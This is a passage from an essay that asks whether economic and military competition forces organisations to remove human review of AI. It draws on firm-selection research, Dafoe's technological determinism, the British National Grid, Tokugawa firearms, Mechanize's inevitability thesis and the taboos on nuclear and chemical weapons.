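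Syverson also gives the best evidence for the other side. In almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied, more productive businesses are more likely to survive. His own 2004 study of ready-mixed concrete, *Market Structure and Productivity*, suggests that competition is the reason. Concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so plants compete only with others nearby. He found fewer very unproductive plants where plants stood close together and builders could easily switch between them.

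Productivity only partly determines whether a business survives. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) studied eleven simple products, including bread, boxes, ice and concrete, for which they could separate the quantity a plant produced from the price it charged. Less efficient plants were more likely to close, but demand, meaning how much customers wanted to buy from a particular plant at a given price, affected survival even more. A firm that keeps human reviewers may therefore survive despite higher costs if enough customers want its service, though it may lose those customers if they come to prefer faster service from a machine.

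Foster, Grim and colleagues list two general reasons why the most productive firm doesn't take over its industry. Expansion becomes less profitable as a firm grows, for instance because it has to lower its prices to find more buyers. Firms also face costs when they adjust, such as the cost of hiring staff and installing equipment.

Management practices are a closer parallel to delegation than productivity in general is, because a firm can choose to adopt them. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and rewarding good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and less likely to go bankrupt. Yet many badly run firms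 remained, especially where competition was weak or a family had passed control to the eldest son.

A correlation of this kind could arise because successful firms can afford better managers. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) therefore ran an experiment at large textile firms in India, reported in *Does Management Matter?* Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the study, then four more months helping a randomly chosen group introduce better practices. Productivity in that group rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known of the practices or had not believed they would be profitable. Competition had not forced them to learn, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and well-run firms grew slowly. Their growth was slow because owners trusted only male relatives to manage new plants. In Winter's terms, growth was only weakly related to profit.

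When some of the same researchers returned nine years later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy. These plants were still much better managed than the others. So firms can go without a profitable practice for years, and can even give one up after it has worked.

Despite computers and global trade, markets in the United States favor productive businesses less strongly than they did in the 1980s. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that the growth of American businesses now responds less to their productivity, so a given lead in productivity brings a smaller lead in growth.

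### Why organisations copy one another

Copying can spread a practice much faster than the failure of firms that lack it can. Suppose adopters have a growth advantage of only 0.02 a year, but other firms also switch at a rate that rises with the adopters' market share. In a year when adopters have 10% of the market, 3% of the remaining firms copy them, and when adopters have half, 15% do. Adopters would then go from 1% to half the market in about 14 years, compared with 230 years without copying. Because copying accounts for nearly all of this speed, the rapid spread of a practice does not show that it gives a large advantage.

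Alchian expected firms to copy each other because they are uncertain. A manager who cannot work out the best policy can still copy companies that are doing well. Copying also protects the manager from blame, since failure looks inexcusable after a bold decision but not after following the usual rules. Alchian thought some copies would turn out better than the original by accident, and that other firms would then copy those.

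The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. Max Weber had argued early in the twentieth century that competition between firms and between states spread bureaucracy because bureaucracy was efficient. DiMaggio and Powell thought competition no longer explained most of the similarity and proposed three other causes.

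One cause is pressure from organisations with power over others. A charity hires accountants because tax law requires proper accounts, and a factory installs pollution controls because a regulator insists on them. Another is imitation, when goals are vague or people do not understand a technology well. DiMaggio and Powell describe a public television station that reorganised itself into divisions, as large companies had done. The executives doubted that the new structure, which duplicated some services, was more efficient, but they thought it would impress the businesses they dealt with. The third cause is professional norms. Managers who took the same degrees, read the same journals and moved between the same firms tend to find the same solution obvious.

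Each of these pressures could spread delegation to AI among firms that gain nothing from it. A bank might remove its reviewers because its consultants recommend it, or because investors expect an "AI strategy". But the same pressures can spread restraint. A law that requires human review makes firms more alike, and so does a medical profession whose members refuse to let a machine prescribe unsupervised. If firms mostly copy one another, whether they delegate depends a good deal on the examples, laws and professional standards they encounter.

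Competitive determinists can answer that the motive makes no difference to a firm with its back to the wall. If lenders refuse money to any bank without AI, the bank must have AI, even if the lenders are wrong about its benefits. This is a fair point about a single bank. But lenders can change their minds, and if human review costs little, an industry that restores it sacrifices little. An industry that gives up a real advantage pays for its decision every year. (Firms may also adopt a practice because they expect a competitive test that has not yet come, which theorists call vicarious selection.)

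### Telling real advantage from fashion

Copying follows real advantage if firms adopt a practice after seeing it work for similar firms and drop it when it doesn't work. Otherwise, the practice may spread because a famous company uses it or because everyone else seems to.

The order in which organisations adopt a practice can help show why they adopt it. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how American cities took up civil service reform, which replaced political appointments with examinations. A city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the reform early on but predicted very little later, which suggests that later adopters took it up because a proper city was now expected to have it. A similar test for AI would be whether the firms that remove human checks are those with the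 most to gain, such as firms that make huge numbers of simple decisions whose errors are cheap to correct. If firms with few decisions and expensive errors remove the checks just as readily, fashion is the more likely explanation.

Results after adoption are a more direct test. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein (2000) studied large American companies that the press associated with popular management techniques such as quality programmes and teamwork. These companies did not perform better financially, but they had better reputations and their chief executives earned more. Managers can therefore have a good personal reason to follow a fashion that does not improve the firm's financial performance, and the market may take a long time to correct them.

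A good test for delegation to AI would need to record what firms actually do. A company may announce that AI agents handle its claims while employees still check most of them, or it may keep a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. Researchers would need to know what share of decisions nobody reviews, how often reviewers overturn the system, and how much mistakes cost, including those that surface years later in court. They could then compare firms that removed human review with similar firms that use the same AI and kept it.

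Well-managed firms may delegate sooner and also be more profitable for other reasons, so the comparison should start before either group changes its policy. Better still, a large insurer could remove the check at randomly chosen branches and keep it at others, much as the researchers in India assigned help to some textile plants. That would measure the effect on costs and errors, but not on the insurer's survival. To learn whether competition eliminates firms that keep their reviewers, researchers would also have to follow those firms, including any that closed or sold themselves to a rival, and find out whether the cost of reviewing contributed to the closure or sale.

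## When does rivalry leave no real choice?

Determinists have a better case if they look at states as well as firms, and over centuries rather than years. A badly run factory can stay open for decades, but a state that falls far behind its neighbours may be conquered. Allan Dafoe made this case in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the strongest reply to the constructivists so far. He argues that constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending on the scale they study.

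### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe calls his theory military-economic adaptationism. It applies under three conditions:

- Military or economic competition between groups is intense and lasts a long time.
- New technology makes new arrangements of people and machines possible.
- Some of these arrangements are superior to the old ones at winning wars or producing wealth.

The theory is about whole arrangements because a machine is seldom much use alone. A railway helps an army only if the state also has coal, timetables and officers who plan around them, so a state that wants the advantage has to accept much of the organisation too.

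If the conditions hold, the theory has three implications. Over long periods, societies grow more powerful by measures such as energy use and travel speed. Groups that decline a superior arrangement eventually adopt it or lose resources to groups that have it. People can then follow their own values mostly in matters that make little difference to the competition, or in important matters only until a stronger rival appears.

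The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe agreed that new devices open doors but said that military and economic competition "forces us through".

The theory doesn't imply that people will like the result. Dafoe's example is farming, which spread over most of the world even though it brought inequality and warfare and probably lowered the typical person's health and welfare for a long time. It plausibly spread because farming feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farmers came to outnumber their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar from AI, with each step making an organisation stronger and leaving ordinary people worse off.

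### Preparing for a war that has not come

Dafoe argues that war can influence everyday decisions about technology even though most states are at peace in most years. The mechanism is vicarious selection, in which people adapt in advance to a test they expect. The historian Walter Vincenti used the idea to explain how engineers design aircraft. They put a model of a wing in a wind tunnel, measure its lift and drag, and discard the bad shapes before anyone has to fly them. Armies try to do the same by running war games and studying other countries' wars. A government may then rebuild its army, railways or even schools to prepare for a war that never happens.

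This extends the theory to peacetime but makes it harder to test. As Dafoe admits, a historian who reads what ministers said at the time may find talk of national greatness and conclude that ideology drove the decision and competition mattered little.

War games are also harder to trust than wind tunnels. Engineers have compared wind tunnel results with thousands of real flights, but generals can rarely compare war games with real wars. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, notes that war is rare and unpredictable, and that AI companies work under the rule of law while war is anarchic. He concludes that success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in combat. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical study of unmanned warfare, argues that new weapons have always given peacetime planners illusions of control, and that a war for survival between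 technological equals escalates until only large numbers of people can settle it. If so, a state that replaced most of its soldiers with machines would be poorly prepared for such a war.

Expected competition can therefore spread a technology that would have done badly in real competition. In such a case, the decision depends on how planners imagine the next war, and people can dispute their assumptions.

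### Free choices and a fixed pattern

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology and society and found that writers' conclusions depended on the scale they studied. Those who studied large scales gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied small scales did not. Misa argued that the second group could not, because no such role is visible at that scale. The two extremes were business historians who explained the structure of modern companies by technology, and labour historians, who followed workers as they reduced the effect of their managers' machines or rejected them.

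Dafoe thinks both groups can be reporting accurately, and compares them to scientists studying water. One shows that wind makes ripples and another that stones make splashes. A third has noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, but cannot explain how the moon could pull on it. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the third, because the pattern is real. Dafoe offers competition as the missing cause of the large patterns in the history of technology.

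The comparison with tides is a little generous to the determinists, because people who find patterns in world history can rarely make predictions as exact as the time of the next high tide. Dafoe's best example of a predictable trend is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. But that is a trend in what engineers can make, and we can infer little from it about what anyone has to do with the chips.

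A simple model shows how free choices can produce a fixed pattern. Imagine 1,000 small states, half of which have conscription. Each state chose its system for its own reasons, such as religion, money or a quarrel at court. Once in a generation the states pair off at random and fight, and the loser adopts the winner's system. When a state with conscription fights one without it, the conscript army wins three times out of four.

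If *p* is the share of states with conscription and *w* is a conscript army's chance of beating a non-conscript army, the share rises on average by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1) in each generation. With *w* at 0.75, a share of 50% rises to 63%, 74%, 84%, 91% and then 95% over five generations, or about 125 years. A historian reading any one court's archives from the start of this period would be right to find a free decision, and another comparing maps from the start and the end would be right to see a uniform result that nobody had planned.

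The model's result depends on Dafoe's conditions. If the two kinds of army win equally often, conscription's share stays near half, and if the wars stop after one generation, it stays at 63%. Even when everyone ends up with conscription, the model leaves much undecided, including how long conscripts serve, who is exempt and whether conscripts can vote.

Some constructivists reject the division into scales. *'Micro' Versus 'Macro' Sociologies of Science and Technology* argues that opposing the two misses something central, because science and technology consist largely of trying to make local results work elsewhere, which can always fail. In the model, the loser copies the winner's system perfectly and at no cost. A real state would need sergeants, barracks and a census, and might fail to get them. Misa (2009), in *Findings follow framings*, later called for ways of moving between small, middle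 and large scales within one inquiry. Dafoe uses two cases that allow this, since historians have studied both the outside pressure and the arguments inside the country.

### Britain's local power stations

Dafoe takes the British case from Thomas Hughes, the historian who wrote about technological momentum. Before the First World War, British towns mostly had their own small electricity systems. Hughes thought this suited a country that valued local government. The law also encouraged small systems. An 1882 Act gave councils the right to buy out a private supplier after 21 years, and companies tended to apply for areas within a single council's boundaries.

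The system was expensive. According to IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, an account from a Scottish engineering institution, the official Williamson Report of 1918 counted at least 600 producers of electricity and found that customers paid much more than they would if larger stations were linked together. The Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* adds that wartime demand from industry had strained the suppliers and exposed their lack of coordination. For Dafoe, this was a way of living that matched people's politics and lasted until conflict made it too costly. (In the 2025 interview he places the change at the Second World War. His 2015 article has the First, which fits the dates much better.)

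The local systems survived the war. Parliament appointed Electricity Commissioners in 1919, but opposition in the House of Lords left them without compulsory powers. In 1926, after a review by Lord Weir, an Act finally set up the Central Electricity Board to build a National Grid. The grid served most of Britain by 1934, as the museum's *Central Electricity Board 1926* records, though local undertakings still owned the power stations and local distributors still sold the electricity. The drawbacks of the old arrangement had become clear during the war, but politicians argued about it for eight years of peace and then kept much of it.

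Their reasons are in dispute. Viscount Peel told the Lords that the bill was meant to produce electricity on the largest possible scale and at "the lowest possible price" (Hansard, 23 November 1926). In *Security of Supply*, Coleman (2019) argues that economic historians have taken this kind of explanation too much at face value. On his account, the state's first concern in peace and war was to keep the power on, even if that made the system somewhat less efficient. A linked network could send electricity around a station disabled by an enemy attack, a strike, sabotage or an accident.

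Coleman's account supports Dafoe's theory by putting military danger near the centre of the story. It also complicates the theory, because strikers and revolutionaries were not foreign rivals. The Act became law in the year of the General Strike, and a government that wants to maintain the electricity supply during a strike would want a grid even without foreign enemies.

Other countries faced similar pressure and responded differently. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* mentions a German law of 1919 that called for the country's electric utilities to be linked and nationalised. Kiesling and Clay's *Innovation, Interconnection, and Institutions* finds that large linked systems in the United States would have been cheaper and more reliable from about the time of the First World War, but that state regulation and the difficulty of coordinating companies held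 them back. The United States still emerged from both world wars stronger than its rivals. It was rich enough to afford some waste in its electricity supply. Competition acts on a country's total strength, so an inefficiency in one industry can last a long time.

Both sides of the debate draw on Hughes's history. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on his work, treats it as a demonstration that the development of large systems is path-dependent and contingent. That is a fair reading of the networks' form and timing. Dafoe's reading better explains why so many governments wanted larger networks at around the same time.

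### Japan's guns

Japan is Dafoe's main case. Its warlords adopted European-style firearms in the sixteenth century and soon made them in large numbers. After 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns ruled a united country and kept most foreigners out. In Dafoe's telling, the shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. This lasted about 200 years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with steamships and heavy cannon, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and said he would come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had been free to do without modern weapons for as long as the West chose not to interfere.

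English-language writers usually take the first half of this story from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin hoped that if one country had given up a terrible weapon, others could too. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the book but doubted its lessons. Perrin thought the episode proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life, but Watt could not see how it did.

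Japanese historians make the more basic objection that Japan did not give up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 firearms, while its warriors owned 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting in 1745 and 586 by 1836. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639. The "sword hunt" of 1588 and later restrictions mainly governed who could wear swords in public, as a mark of rank.

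*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) had already corrected Perrin in English. It treats the gun as an object whose meaning changed with its owner, a pattern that resembles the one Pinch and Bijker describe. Villagers used matchlocks as farm tools to protect their crops from boars, while samurai practised shooting the same guns as a martial art.

Parts of the old story are true. The shogunate restricted gunmaking and paid gunmakers a stipend whether or not they produced anything. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by the end of the century. Yet historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 firearms were in circulation during the period. The technology was never forgotten, but it improved little while European weapons got much better.

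Dafoe presents Japan as a community that chose to go against military efficiency and was later overruled. In the better-documented account, nobody needed better guns once the wars ended, so nobody put much effort into making them. This still supports military-economic adaptationism, which predicts that the pressure to improve weapons will fade when competition does. But the case cannot show that refusing a weapon on principle must fail when a rival is a threat, because Japan did not make such a refusal under threat.

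Neither Perrin nor Dafoe was looking for it, but the Japanese record also shows long and fairly successful control over how people used the guns they kept. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villages decided who could hold a licensed gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. Lords and protesting villagers rarely shot at each other. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement, since a lord who fired on his villagers risked losing his legitimacy among them. These controls worked among people who lived under one government and expected to keep dealing with each other, a group that did not include Perry.

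By 1853 Japan had very little choice about whether to acquire modern weapons, but more about how and on what terms. Different groups fought for fifteen years over how to respond, and restoring the emperor was one answer among several. Geography had a lot to do with the timing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a state on the Asian steppe would never have had two centuries to fall behind. Vicarious selection did little to help the shogunate. The Japanese had watched Europeans force their way into China, but it took steamships in their own waters to bring the regime down.

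Dafoe likes the case because it is clear-cut. He says most others are not, because societies also copy powerful neighbours out of admiration, which is hard to separate from fear. This is a serious concession, because a theory about all of history needs more than one clear-cut case.

### Where the pressure is weak

Dafoe accepts that competition determines outcomes least among rivals who share laws and norms, and most in military competition between rivals who share neither. Two supermarkets may want to ruin each other, but the law forbids them to burn down each other's shops, and a new food safety law binds both at once. Perry and the shogunate, by contrast, had no common court and no shared norms about how to treat each other.

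Most modern states fall somewhere between the supermarkets and Perry. In the interview, Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal and that the world has much more of a common culture than it had a century ago. Wiblin said that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of a French invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe answered that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still move domestic politics in nearly every country. They do, but they can have this effect even when they are false. Taboos on particular weapons are a further difficulty for the claim that rivalry leaves no real choice, because the states that observe them do have armed rivals.

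The other limit is that selection stories can be made to fit any outcome. If a state adopts a new weapon, a theorist can say that competition forced it to, and if it doesn't, that the competition was too weak or too brief, or that the weapon wasn't really superior. Dafoe recognises this danger. The remedy is to judge the rivalry and the advantage before looking at who won. This is possible for 1853, since anyone who compared Perry's cannon with Japan's coastal defences could have seen which were stronger. It is also possible for the British grid, because the Williamson Report criticised the old system's costs eight years before Parliament replaced it.

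It is harder to tell whether rivalry left no real choice in much of military history. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, especially when they write about "military revolutions" caused partly by a new technology. A supporter of Dafoe would naturally turn to these histories for evidence, but some of that evidence may already be based on the determinism it is used to support.

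Dafoe also treats his theory as a special case of a broader one, sociotechnical selectionism, in which practices spread or disappear for many reasons. Constructivist theories are special cases of it too. Victorian racing cyclists, for example, selected tyres by speed, much as wars select armies. The broader theory has room for both sides but resolves less of the dispute than it seems to, because they can agree that something selected the air tyre or the National Grid and still disagree completely about what it was.

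### Institutions, beliefs and AI

Constructivists can accept that rivalry is real and still argue that institutions decide how a state responds. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that the United States is adapting badly to military AI because of its institutions, not its technology. He compares three systems of buying weapons and treats Ukraine separately because it has had to adopt them during a war. In his view, shortages push America's adversaries towards deadlier choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. Determinists will see selection in this, since the armies under most pressure adapt fastest, while constructivists will notice that rich and powerful states have kept buying weapons in very different ways. Both are right so far, but a major war between those states would test whether the differences can last.

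Although Dafoe's article defends determinism, Dotson (2015) cites it in a study of how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. He worries that such beliefs are bad for democracy, and applies the idea to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that inventors should not need approval in advance.

Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He knows the objection that talk of inevitable AI keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. He replies that a naive idea of what is possible also does harm, because people will waste effort on changes that the system fully counteracts. He would rather they look for interventions with lasting effects. One of his examples is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car and had ready when cars began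 to spread. He sees AI safety research the same way, but warns that it is hard to find two workable paths and harder still to foresee where each will lead.

He is also sceptical of many claims about path dependence. He argues that the main methods for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that once it was, somebody was bound to find out what they could do. This is a good argument about whether and when powerful AI arrives, but it doesn't bear directly on whether a person must be able to check and reverse what the system does, because cheap computing makes AI possible either way.

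### When rivalry binds

Dafoe's theory and the two cases suggest that rivalry leaves a group no real choice about a technology only when all of the following are true:

- The group could lose its independence or its livelihood, and could lose it faster than it could catch up. Britain could muddle through with local power stations for years, but the shogunate had only about seven months between Perry's visits.
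- No law, treaty or shared norm restrains the rivals, and they cannot agree on one in time.
- The technology gives a large advantage in the contest itself, by a measure that doesn't depend on knowing who won.
- No version that the group would accept gives nearly the same advantage.
- The contest comes, or the rivals have a reliable way to test what would win it. Otherwise they are acting on a forecast.

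## Is the course of technology fixed, or have societies refused useful technologies?

In Dafoe's theory, people have considerable freedom to choose their technologies wherever rivalry is weak or slow to act. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, see much less. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy and sells AI companies simulated office work for training their systems. They argue that physics and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will develop, and in roughly what order. In their view, a government that bans one technology and subsidises another only delays the result.

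### The argument from Mechanize

Like Heilbroner, the three founders start from simultaneous discoveries. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues think GPT-4 also came soon after it became possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

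Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519. The two peoples had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, the number zero, money, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They acknowledge that many countries restrict nuclear power and that nobody is known to have cloned a human being. But they argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do much the same job for nearly the same price, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They therefore claim only that efforts to stop a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". In their view, governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not do without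 it.

Barnett and colleagues think full automation by AI fits this description. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean one room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody in them. This example supports removing labour more strongly than removing control, because the owner of a thousand robots may still want one person to watch them, stop them and correct their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues give no separate reason to think competition requires removing that person too.

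Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. A commercial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but the advertisement shows that they still leave much to human choice. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, so they accept that its timing depends on what people do. The blogger Nick R.J. adds that Mechanize could also choose the form of automation, by building partial automation that keeps people involved.

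### What multiple discovery proves

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who called independent multiple discoveries "the dominant pattern" in science and thought that discoveries made only once were what needed explaining. But multiple discovery can be common even when people miss a great deal. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have one taker, 264 have two or more, and 368 have none. So more than 40% of the apples that anyone finds are found by more than one person, even though more than a third of all the apples are missed.

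A determinist can reply that people will try again next year. This is a fair reply for science, but a determinist who makes it accepts that the timing isn't fixed. In Arthur's model of increasing returns, timing matters because a technology that arrives first can keep its lead over a better one.

Merton's pattern of multiple discovery supports determinism about whether somebody will find a technology, but it is little evidence about whether people will use it, in which form or on whose terms. Gray's design shows that Americans would have had a telephone in the 1870s without Bell, but not who would run the network. A private near-monopoly ran it for decades in the United States, while the Post Office ran most of it in Britain from 1912. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it spread much less there, partly because a Chinese printer needs thousands of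 different characters.

The comparison with the Aztecs does concern use, but the Aztecs and the Spaniards were not rivals before 1519, so rivalry between them cannot explain why they were alike. If the comparison supports any determinism, it is the older kind, in which similar problems lead people to similar machines, and not the competitive kind. The comparison also lists only similarities, omitting differences such as steel, horses, ocean-going ships and the cart.

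### Wheels on toys

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save them (*Technocalvinism*, 2025). His main historical example is the absence of carts in ancient Mexico, where craftsmen put wheels on toys but nobody used wheels for transport. The Maya city of Coba had a raised road more than sixty miles long but no carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago is not convinced, because people could have pushed handcarts, and the Incas, who had llamas, loaded them instead of harnessing them to carts.

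This is a good example of people inventing something and not adopting it, but it is weaker evidence that they refused an advantage. Llamas are small, Inca roads climbed mountains by flights of steps, and Europeans seem to have made little use of the wheelbarrow until the Middle Ages. If carts would have helped only a little, their absence is not a problem for determinists.

Drago expects this kind of answer and objects that it makes the theory unfalsifiable, because Mechanize can say that any technology people adopted early offered a decisive advantage and that any they left alone did not. The objection is fair, since Barnett and colleagues never say how large an "overwhelming" advantage is. A month later, they made the same complaint about their own critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). As with Dafoe's theory, the remedy is to estimate a technology's advantage before looking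 at whether people adopted it.

Renewable energy is a stronger example for Drago. Governments paid for wind turbines and solar panels for years while coal was cheaper, engineers learned by building them, and wind and solar now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Whether a technology has a good substitute therefore depends partly on whether somebody has paid to develop one, although Barnett and colleagues treat the substitutes for nuclear power as given. Drago wants investors to give the same early support to AI that assists workers. He thinks its makers could learn faster than the makers of full automation because they would have more customers. But he warns that the chance may pass once many of those customers have lost their wages, and he admits that he cannot guarantee success.

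Drago is less persuasive about motives. He argues that Mechanize calls automation inevitable because it needs to recruit scarce talent, and that people who really thought their cause inevitable would not have to work for it. But a company can believe automation is inevitable and still want to get there first. Drago is also recruiting for a cause, since Workshop Labs builds AI systems that each serve one person.

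### A determinist's reply

*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much more of Mechanize's premise. It argues that how people produce things goes far to explain how they live. For example, ploughing rewards physical strength and hoeing does not, and societies that farmed with hoes tended to be less patriarchal. But the essay also points out that a good deal of water is not at the bottom of a valley, since some lies in mountain lakes and some has been ice for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still farm without most modern machines, though the essay concedes that a feudal neighbour would once have conquered them.

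The writer's best example is the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern distant colonies forever, so they would have become independent in any case. Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if full automation is as certain as independence was, people would still have good reason to fight over its terms. This argument is hard for Mechanize to answer because it accepts, for the sake of argument, Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable.

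The writer's determinism also makes them more afraid of AI. Much like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that governments that no longer need people's work will have less reason to treat people well. But Kulveit dismisses the Mechanize essay, objecting that it leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at deliberately acting together. Barnett also once left more room for this possibility. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that he had argued that tightening regulation might hold back AI research for 50 years.

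### Seven cases

The narrower claim is that nobody can forgo a quick, overwhelming advantage. The table gives rough answers for seven cases in which people tried to hold a technology back.

| What people held back from | Advantage, and how soon it comes | Substitutes | Could rivals watch each other? | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Overwhelming, at once | An ally's protection | Mostly, through inspections and satellites | Since 1945 for most states |
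| Using nuclear weapons | Large in some battles, at once | Conventional bombs | Yes | Since 1945 |
| Using chemical weapons | Modest against troops with masks, at once | Explosives | Use, yes; stocks, only partly | Since 1918, with repeated violations |
| Making biological weapons | Doubtful, since germs are hard to aim | Most other weapons | Hardly | Treaty since the 1970s; the Soviet Union cheated |
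| Cloning people | Small, after decades | Ordinary reproduction | Partly, through clinics | About 30 years |
| Building nuclear power stations | A few per cent of electricity costs, over decades | Coal, gas, imports, later wind and sun | Yes | Over 30 years in Italy |
| Spreading strong encryption | Large for online business, at once | None as good | No | Less than ten years of serious effort |

Barnett and colleagues choose nuclear weapons as the true test because nothing else has comparable power. AI Impacts counts only about ten countries that have them, far fewer than could build them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990.

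The record fits the prediction that somebody will build an overwhelming weapon, but not the further idea that every rival must then build one too. The claim about AI depends on that further idea. However, American weapons protected many of the states that held back, such as Japan and West Germany, so these states had a substitute of a kind for weapons of their own. A determinist can also argue that the penalty for restraint may be terrible even if it comes years later. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

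### Why armies left weapons unused

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam and Iraq, which had none. She credits a norm that developed after 1945 and made using nuclear weapons seem illegitimate.

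The temptation to break the norm was weaker than it might seem. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that they would do little good against scattered troops in forests, and that American bases would be much better targets if the other side obtained similar weapons. Public support for a nuclear strike may rise when its military advantage is greater. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans about an imaginary strike on a terrorist laboratory, and about half preferred a nuclear strike when they read that it was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. People answering a survey risk nothing, but the result is what we would expect if the narrower claim were true.

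Chemical weapons are a similarly mixed case. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War but hardly at all on the European battlefields of the Second, although the main powers had large stocks. Richard Price, another political scientist, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military drawbacks can explain this. He attributed it partly to political accidents, including an 1899 Hague declaration that banned gas shells before any army had used them in battle. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first, and it kept the promise even on Pacific islands where Japan could hardly have retaliated with gas.

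Fear of retaliation explains much of the remaining restraint. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iran and Syria against its own people, and in each case the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies knew nothing about, but it held back partly because Hitler's advisers mistakenly told him that the Allies probably had it too. A false belief about a rival's weapons helped keep Germany from using its own, though the same kind of error could as easily start an arms race.

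Biological weapons show the risk of agreements that nobody can check. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but, as AI Impacts notes, kept developing them. The United States suffered no defeat as a result, but it still had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons may never have offered much of an advantage.

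### The price of refusing nuclear power

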